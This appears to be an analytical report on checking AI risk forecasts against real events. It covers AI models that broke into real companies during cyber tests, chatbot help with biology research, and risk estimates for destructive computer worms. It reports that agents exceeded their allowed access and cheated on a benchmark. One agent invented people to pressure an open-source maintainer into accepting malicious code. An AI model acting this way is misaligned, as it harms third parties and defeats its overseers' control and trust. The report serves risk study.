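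One result would prove little, since a good forecaster who says 70% should be wrong three times in ten. Over 20 predictions of which 14 came true, forecasters who always said 70% would have an average Brier score of 0.21, and those who always said 40% would have 0.30 (lower is better). Even then, the first group might just be more pessimistic about AI in general. The register should include models with low capability scores as well as high ones, because the capability score is useful only if it helps forecasters tell which models attackers will use successfully.

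The access condition would exclude many of the highest-scoring models, whose risks matter most. For those models, the register could instead include a prediction about authorized testers, such as how often they will break into defended company networks with the model's help. That would test whether the score predicts success against realistic targets, but not what criminals would do.

Each prediction would take 18 months to resolve, and by then newer models would probably have replaced the model it was about. The results would still help developers that run the same kind of test on the newer models, because they would show how much that test had improved earlier forecasts.

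## When models under test broke into real systems

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real organizations during tests of their hacking ability. These incidents provide facts that are usually missing when attackers use AI. The testers knew which model they were running and what instructions and tools it had, and some knew how many times they had run it. For GTG-1002, by contrast, the version of Claude is unknown. The targets were also real companies with their existing defences, rather than networks built for testing.

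### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which models must produce working exploits. Some agents got stuck on their tasks, reached the internet and looked for answers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out most of this activity. GPT-5.6 Sol itself reproduced one exploit and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

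In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems. They took full control of at least one machine, gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They exploited several previously unknown flaws and used login credentials that users had exposed online. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, another AI cloud platform, and into OpenAI's own research systems. Other attempts failed, but OpenAI doesn't say how many.

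Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible, so that model's scores could not have influenced its first account. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July. The case therefore has both the victim's record of the damage and the developer's record of what the agents did.

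Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes an episode in May, when agents in an unrelated training run used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the two events are connected. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident, so more may come out in court. OpenAI rejects the allegations, Khaama Press reports.

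### Claude, Gemini and Muse Spark

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organizations, all during capture-the-flag tasks that the testing company Irregular built. The task instructions wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access.

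In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

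The search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. Anthropic found it in August, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. So even a developer with complete logs can overlook an intrusion by its own model. The two victim organizations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its July report had not noticed anything either.

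Google's case also came from an Irregular test, in May. Gemini entered the systems of three companies, guessing a password at one and using login details it had found in public repositories at the others, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. A Google executive quoted in Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* said the model stopped each time. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that it apparently retrieved no information.

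Google confirmed the break-ins only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. It told reporters it saw no need to announce them because its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). If other developers reason the same way, the public cases will over-represent models that did not stop.

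Meta has said less about its incident. One of its models exploited a vulnerability in another company's service, according to a statement in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed person who said the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta says the attack was not advanced.

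Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive blamed a configuration error by his company and said the models had not subverted its safeguards. The Anthropic, Google and Meta cases all arose in one company's tests, so they are weak evidence of how common such accidents are elsewhere.

A later accident could easily be mistaken for a crime. In October, a security researcher was testing ARTEX, the AI attack tool that the FBI warned about in November, when the tool took customers' contact details and parts of sales and support conversations from WorkOS, an American technology company. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that WorkOS noticed five days after the first access, after the mass download had ended.

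The researcher then came forward, and WorkOS and an outside firm confirmed from technical evidence that his tool was responsible. By his own account, the intrusion was accidental and he deleted the data. Without his admission, investigators might well have added WorkOS to the list of ARTEX crime victims. Origo does not name the model behind the tool, so the case cannot be used to check that model's capability score.

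### The 122 runs at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* gives the clearest denominator of these cases, 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges in July 2026. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, the models acted against real people and organizations without AISI's authorization.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
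|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. None of the most serious attempts succeeded, and AISI found no resulting harm. The 8% therefore measures how often agents stepped outside the test, not how often serious intrusions succeeded. AISI calls the margin narrow in several cases because only an alert person stopped the agent, but real targets also have alert people, unlike most cyber ranges.

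The runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and files that later agents found and used. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. The gap between 21% and 3% would be unlikely to arise by chance in independent runs, but given these problems, the true difference between the two models could be much smaller.

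Anthropic's totals are harder to turn into a rate. Six runs out of 141,006 is one in 23,500, and seven out of 481 million is one in 69 million. The second rate is about 3,000 times lower, mainly because Anthropic had searched many more transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. A useful rate would need the number of runs in which Claude reached the internet and tried to attack something there.

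Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organization disclosed such incidents on the same day as AISI, and that some of the attempts the two organizations found were successful.

### What the scores would have led one to expect

For several of these models, the closest published score is for a related model, because the developer never released the one tested or did not identify it.

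| Model in the incident | Closest published score | Result against real systems | Expected from the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Opus 4.6: average of 16 of 32 steps in AISI's simulated company network | Entered third-party systems | Probably, if protection was weak |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8: 16.6% on CyScenarioBench, the test of complete attacks | Extracted data from one company | Yes, given its weak protection |
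| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% on CyScenarioBench | Code ran on 15 systems; entered a security company's database | Yes |
| Anthropic's internal model | None; Anthropic rates it roughly equal to Mythos 5 | Entered one company's application | Yes |
| OpenAI's internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5: 120 of 898 ExploitGym tasks; finished AISI's network in 3 of 10 attempts | Deep access to Hugging Face | Only in part |
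| Gemini, version unspecified | No match possible | Entered three companies | Cannot be judged |
| Muse Spark 1.1, according to unnamed sources | No confirmed match | Entered one company | Cannot be judged |

The three Claude incidents in Anthropic's July report needed much less skill than the models had shown in tests. Anthropic says the models used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords, and exploited no complex vulnerabilities. A model that can get halfway through a simulated network should be able to break into a badly protected company, and these models did. This modestly confirms the scores, because AISI's earlier results came only from simulated networks. The incidents don't show how the models would perform against well-defended targets, since a model that scans 9,000 systems will tend to end up in one of the weakest.

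Hugging Face was a harder target, and few people would have expected what happened there from GPT-5.5's scores. One reason is that OpenAI's internal model was newer than GPT-5.5. Another is that tests usually score each run separately, whereas these agents shared what they found. Financial Express reports that there were more than 1,000 of them. If each of 1,000 agents had an independent 1% chance of finding a flaw the attack needed, a single agent would almost always fail, but the chance that at least one succeeded would be over 99.99%, and that agent could then tell the others.

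ExploitGym was a poor guide to what the agents could do. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their shared message board came from those 198. Agents stuck on these tasks still broke into a company, so the unsolved tasks did not mark the limit of their ability. Most of those agents had also already obtained the right answer by cheating, which can inflate a benchmark score because OpenAI's grading did not check how they got it. The break-in is better evidence of ability, since an agent can't take control of a production server by looking up the answer.

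The scores did not indicate whether a model would attack a real target or stop. Anthropic's internal model stopped, while Mythos 5, which was about as capable, continued. The internal model may have stopped by chance, because it usually continued the attack when researchers reran it from earlier points. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

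Anthropic at first attributed the break-ins to the models' belief that everything they saw was simulated. It withdrew this explanation after concluding that Claude's reasoning was biased towards finding reasons to continue. The correction matters a great deal for predicting a model's behaviour, but it has little bearing on the model's skill, since a guessed password works whatever the model believes. Siddik, writing before the fuller reports appeared, classed OpenAI's and Anthropic's first accounts as preliminary because the organizations involved had written them. Anthropic's correction supports that caution, though it concerns why the models acted, not which systems they reached.

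### How these incidents differ from attacks

These agents were all trying to finish a test, not to gain money or secrets for their own sake, so the harm they caused is a poor measure of what they could have done. The agents at Hugging Face were looking for benchmark answers. A criminal with the same access might have taken far more or demanded a ransom. But a criminal also has to choose a worthwhile victim and avoid arrest, which the agents did not do.

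The developers had also switched off safeguards that ordinary users face. Anthropic later tested the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 and found they would have blocked its three main incidents. The results are therefore more relevant to open-weight models, or to anyone who gets around the filters, than to the products most people can buy. The models also had plenty of computing power, which an attacker would have to pay for or steal. Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and OpenAI says agents using extreme amounts of reasoning drove the Hugging Face incident.

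Apart from AISI's runs, the incidents became known because something had gone wrong, and reviewers then looked for break-ins, not every failed attempt on a real system. Planned tests could record those failures too. Bloomberg reports that Irregular's chief executive and AISI both favour giving models controlled access to realistic online environments. If a company agreed to be the target, testers could set the number of attempts in advance and let the company's security staff defend as usual.

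Like the incidents of 2026, such tests would not show how often criminals will choose to use these models or how much the models would help them.

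## Risks with almost no events: biology and the most severe cyberattacks

Investigators miss many AI-enabled intrusions, but they have found enough to compare with test scores. By contrast, as of November 2026 there seemed to be no public record of a biological attack carried out with AI's help. Estimates of this risk are mostly evaluation-anchored, meaning their main evidence is a test score rather than a count of events. The most destructive cyberattacks present a similar problem, because very few have happened and ordinary intrusions are a poor guide to them.

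### What is on record in biology

Much of the public evidence comes from experts who tested chatbots. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a New York Times story, describes how an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test its chatbot before release. Its answers included instructions for planning a massacre. Other scientists shared transcripts with similarly detailed answers. The transcripts show how chatbots answer experts, but not whether anyone could carry out the instructions.

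*From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) starts its discussion of toxin plots from the same story, so the two articles are not independent evidence. Toxins also differ from the weapons that worry forecasters most because they do not spread from person to person, so even a successful toxin attack would be a poor check on an estimate of epidemics.

Mediafax's *WSJ: ChatGPT a oferit instrucțiuni despre crearea armelor biologice*, a Romanian summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that OpenAI banned accounts whose users had asked how to make poisons or biological weapons, and that ChatGPT had given instructions in some cases. One person who asked about a poison also mentioned killing their parents. OpenAI did not alert the authorities, and no federal law required it to.

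Users put similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok. People familiar with the exchanges said it was unclear whether the users were really trying to make weapons or were testing the chatbots. Some may therefore have been testers like Relman.

Terrorists do use AI for other kinds of attack. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) analyses twelve violent plots that chatbots supported, with a focus on Europe and North America. A Cambridge researcher who interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram found that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", although some of them said it had considered mass-casualty weapons.

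The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* also reports a rare outcome from these interviews. One faction used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Following AI's advice on a physical task can evidently be much harder than getting it.

People would notice an epidemic that killed 100,000, but investigators could miss its cause. Anthropic points out that a deliberate release of a virus already in circulation would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak. Even if investigators found an attacker, they might never learn that a chatbot had helped.

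### The biology cases in Anthropic's report

The hacking section of Anthropic's September 2026 report describes victims and stolen data. The biology section has neither, and instead presents five cases of research that could serve either medicine or weapons development. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish evidence of this kind.

| Case | What users wanted | What Claude provided | Result reported |
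|---|---|---|---|
| A platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models | A grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous | Safeguards blocked the application; Claude later edited some of the research output | The work apparently went beyond a proposal |
| A researcher studying bird flu in mammals | Study design, data analysis and editing | Mainly clerical help from two of Anthropic's weakest models | A research plan in its early stages |
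| A customer of an access reseller | A grant application for poxvirus research | A complete draft in about an hour, from Opus 5 | A draft application |
| A researcher studying venoms | A catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimize them | Help that safeguards mostly did not block | A research tool with a stated medical purpose |
| A researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme | Computational design and progress reports | Help that safeguards mostly did not block | Reports that deliberately kept the toxins' identities vague |

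The five cases are records of requests for research help, and several of the requests succeeded. None of the cases includes an attack, a victim or a release. Anthropic describes the users as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. It says the cases are evidence of dual-use research, associated with "state actors of concern", by people who routinely evade its controls, and are not evidence of imminent threats.

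Even with a complete log of biology work, outsiders would be unsure what to count as misuse. Breaking into a company's network without permission is an offence whatever the motive, and the commands in a log can establish that it happened. But the same experiment on a virus may be a step towards a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not say how many of the rest it considered dangerous.

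The bird flu case comes closest to comparing a test with real use. Anthropic's tests had indicated that the older models could not do expert-level biology, and its investigators judged that the researcher had gained little from the models. These findings agree, but they are not independent because the same company produced both, as with OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 and the hackers of 2023.

### How researchers estimate the risk

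Estimates of biological risk often start from written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory planning. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models outperform experts on several of these tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory problems. But experts write the questions in technical language, while the usual worry is about novices, who may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

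Researchers estimate risk from capability scores by asking people for forecasts. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% assuming AI models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a virology test. FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* specifies that the forecasts were for 2028.

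The fivefold increase comes entirely from the experts' judgement, since there are no data linking test scores to epidemics. Most of the experts did not expect a model to beat humans on the virology test until after 2030, but one already had, according to a TIME article republished by Wish Pittsburgh. This could mean that the higher figure was already closer to the truth, but the experts may also be wrong about how the test relates to epidemics.

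*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses a simple mathematical model, past cases and expert estimates to assess how AI could affect the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. If AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and a study of attack planning also found a significant effect, the yearly chance of such an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

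GovAI equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year. If that figure refers to the half-percentage-point increase, the average epidemic would kill about 2 million people (10,000 ÷ 0.005). The estimate therefore depends as much on the assumed size of an epidemic as on its probability, and test scores provide no information about size.

Past attacks provide only a weak starting point for such calculations. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and no known terrorist attack has caused an epidemic on the scale FRI asked about. Accidents complicate the count. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, a related FRI survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, defines "human-caused" to include accidental releases. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, so people disagree about whether the count for the past century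 is zero. One such epidemic in 100 years would mean a rate of 1% a year, more than three times the experts' baseline.

AI developers can decide on safeguards without estimating the yearly probability of an attack. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices. Anthropic gives a similar reason for restricting its recent models. Such a decision, like a precautionary cyber rating, could be made whether the risk is large or zero, so making it again for a second model adds no evidence about how often attacks will happen.

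### What four quiet years can show

By late 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, there had been no known AI-assisted epidemic. If events occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is:

probability of no event = e^(−yearly rate × years)

At a rate of 0.3% a year, the probability of four years without an event is 98.8%. At 1.5% a year, it is 94.2%. Four years without an event are therefore about 1.05 times as likely at the lower rate. Someone who began by considering the two rates equally likely should now consider the lower one 51% likely.

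Even this slightly overstates the evidence, because the 1.5% estimate assumes capabilities that models did not have in 2022. If only the last year counts, the ratio is 1.01 to 1. It would take about 250 years without an event for the ratio to reach 20 to 1 in favour of the lower rate.

Statisticians use the rule of three for such cases. If an event has not occurred in a number of years, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its yearly rate is about 3 divided by that number. The 3 comes from the formula above, since e^(−3) is about 5%. After four years without such an epidemic, the limit is 0.75 a year, so the data exclude only rates of about three epidemics every four years or higher. Excluding a yearly rate of 1.5% would take 200 years without an epidemic.

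Counts of ordinary intrusions are much more informative. Suppose one forecaster expects 20 recorded AI-enabled intrusions in a year, another expects 40, and investigators record 40. The evidence favours the second forecaster by:

(40 ÷ 20)^40 × e^(−(40 − 20)) ≈ 2,300 to 1

This calculation assumes constant detection, since a doubled detection rate would raise the first forecaster's expectation to 40 as well.

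The intrusions must also be independent, but hackers often attack many victims in one campaign. If the 40 intrusions came from four campaigns with ten victims each, the fair comparison would be between forecasts of two and four campaigns, and the ratio would be only 2.2 to 1. Counting each victim of the PaperCut campaign as a separate event, for example, would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

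### A laboratory test with novices

Researchers can't observe enough epidemics, but they can test some of the steps that would have to come before one. Hong and colleagues tested whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that modelled the production of a virus, using a harmless one. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

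The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random and assessed the results without knowing who had used AI. The trial's main measure, which they registered beforehand, was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

A difference of one person is too small to show whether AI helped or hurt. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. When Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants, they expected far more people to succeed, with or without AI. RAND's trial with hacking challenges had a similar problem.

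Other results suggest a modest benefit. On the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. An analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

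The trial also suggests some reasons why high test scores did not lead to more success. The chatbots gave usable step-by-step instructions for some tasks but often made mistakes on one that required precise choices of material. Participants who used the chatbots more did no better on the cell task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because video is better for learning hands-on work.

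Parry and colleagues had asked 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the outcome.

| Group | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI. Their median forecast was 27%, but only 5.2% succeeded in the trial, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%. They may have been right about the relative effect, though. Their median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.3, and the trial's interval for that ratio extends to 2.62.

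Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters gave new estimates in light of the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was small for such a large error, but beginners' laboratory skills are only one part of the risk. Most of the forecasters' estimates also covered accidents, which can happen in laboratories where no beginners work.

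Hong and colleagues list the trial's limits. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, because the researchers provided both. They did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, and some tasks were easier than in real work. The trial also did not involve a dangerous virus, a skilled biologist with harmful intentions, or any attempt to release a biological agent. Its models date from mid-2025, so Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate for newer models.

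### Computer worms that destroy data

There are more events for the most severe cyberattacks than for biology, but far fewer than for ordinary hacking. Halstead and Righetti (2026) study one kind of severe cyberattack for GovAI in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, and the worms in this study also encrypt, erase or corrupt data.

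Two such worms each caused at least $1 billion in damage between 2009 and 2025. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. Two events in that period give a rate of about 13% a year, but with so few events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5% to 45%.

The two events were not independent either. Both happened in 2017 and used hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and another group had leaked. Counting them as one episode gives a rate of about 6%.

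The leak suddenly gave outsiders an ability they had lacked, and attackers used it in both worms within about two months. Halstead and Righetti therefore consider getting such "elite exploits", which spread through widely used software without any action by the victim, the main obstacle to building a destructive worm. The events of 2017 support the idea that removing this obstacle can lead to harm quickly, but they don't show how many people would use AI to do the same.

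To estimate AI's effect, GovAI described to cybersecurity experts and superforecasters a hypothetical test result in which access to an AI model lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. It asked them to assume that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards. Between 17 and 21 people answered each round of the survey.

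The median expert thought this capability would raise the chance of a worm causing $10 billion in damage in 2026 to 41%, about 3.5 times the baseline. The median superforecaster said 15%, three times the baseline. Like SaferAI's models of cybercrime, Halstead and Righetti's own risk model combines estimates of attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack, and the damage they would do. Its results imply that expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

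Some answers were much higher than the limited outcome data would suggest. Even without better AI, the median expert expected such worms to cause about $15 billion in total damage in 2026, and the median superforecaster expected $10 billion. The historical average is around $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti find these baseline answers implausible and give them less weight. The historical average is also an imperfect standard, since they estimate that worse versions of the 2017 worms could have cost about $100 billion, and one such event would raise the average sharply.

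The survey took place before Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected AI to reach the hypothetical capability in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now call those dates conservative. They had not examined Mythos in depth, but found it hard to rule out that a downloadable version without safeguards would qualify. If GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, as Lambert believes, such a model may already exist. Nobody seems to have tested it with moderately skilled hackers, which would settle whether it meets GovAI's condition.

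Quiet years would test the worm forecasts faster than the biological ones, though still slowly:

| Risk | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Time needed to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-caused epidemic, FRI's median expert | 0.3% a year | 1.5% a year | About 250 years without an event |
| $10 billion worm, GovAI's median superforecaster | 5% a year | 15% a year | About 27 years without an event |
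| $10 billion worm, GovAI's median expert | 12% a year | 41% a year | 7 to 8 years without an event |
| Ordinary intrusions, invented example | 20 recorded a year | 40 recorded a year | About 6 months with intrusions at the lower rate |

### Why ordinary intrusions do not fill the gap

The many recorded intrusions are of little use for validating forecasts of rare, severe attacks, because they mostly involve different abilities. The attackers in Anthropic's cases largely used familiar methods that do not require an advanced exploit. Evidence that AI makes these methods easier to use is therefore weak evidence that it can help someone build malware as destructive as NotPetya.

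The motives also differ. Criminals who want ransoms usually prefer targets they can choose and negotiate with. Halstead and Righetti think these criminals would be more likely to make targeted attacks than to release a worm. States have carried out the major recent worm attacks, while individual hackers regularly released less destructive worms between 1998 and 2005. A rise in ransomware does not show whether individual hackers would start releasing worms again if AI gave them the means.

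Extrapolating from small losses to large ones also means assuming how quickly attacks become rarer as damage increases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 attacks a year each cause at least $1 million in damage. If a tenfold increase in damage makes attacks ten times rarer, an attack causing at least $10 billion happens once in ten years on average. If it makes them about 32 times rarer, such an attack happens once in 1,000 years. The 1,000 smaller attacks are consistent with both assumptions, so they can't show which estimate for $10 billion attacks is right, even though the two differ a hundredfold.

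We can still check parts of a worm forecast against ordinary intrusions. Halstead and Righetti think it is plausible that 90% of users of popular software install an update within two weeks to three months. The PaperCut attacker started four days after the security advisory, which suggests that AI-assisted attackers can act while many systems are still vulnerable. This supports the forecast's timing assumption, but not its assumptions about elite exploits or attackers' willingness to use them.

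Laboratory work can also provide evidence. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, demonstrated an AI-driven worm that spread through a network of servers, workstations and connected devices, using computing power from the machines it infected. This is evidence that such a worm can work under test conditions, but not that it would spread far among companies trying to stop it.

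### Do the tests exaggerate the biological risk?

The lack of a biological attack since AI models beat experts on virology tests is weak evidence that the tests exaggerate the danger. It does count against some extreme claims. A prediction in 2022 that AI would create a 50% yearly chance of an epidemic would have implied only a 6% chance of four years without one. But four years without an epidemic can't distinguish between FRI's estimates of 0.3% and 1.5%, because that outcome was very likely under both.

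An absence of attacks could also have causes unrelated to the tests' accuracy. Few people may want to cause an epidemic, and those who do may lack materials or a laboratory. Safeguards may have stopped some of these people. They blocked the grant application in Anthropic's first case, although that user was a scientist and not a known attacker. Others may have tried and failed without anyone noticing.

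The laboratory trial gives the sceptic a much better argument. About 95% of participants failed the core sequence, even though they used models that scored very well on written tests. This is direct evidence that using a high-scoring model does not make most novices capable laboratory workers within eight weeks. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who are better at recognizing a chatbot's mistakes, and about models released since the trial.

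The low rates are an equal problem for people who believe the higher estimates. A forecast of 1.5% a year is almost impossible to refute by waiting, so anyone who relies on it should say which earlier result would change their mind. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to do this. The median forecast for the yearly risk of an outbreak was 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded with AI.

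The forecasters also predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Researchers could check those predictions within months by repeating the trial, but they would need more participants to measure AI's effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10%, they would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as in 2025.
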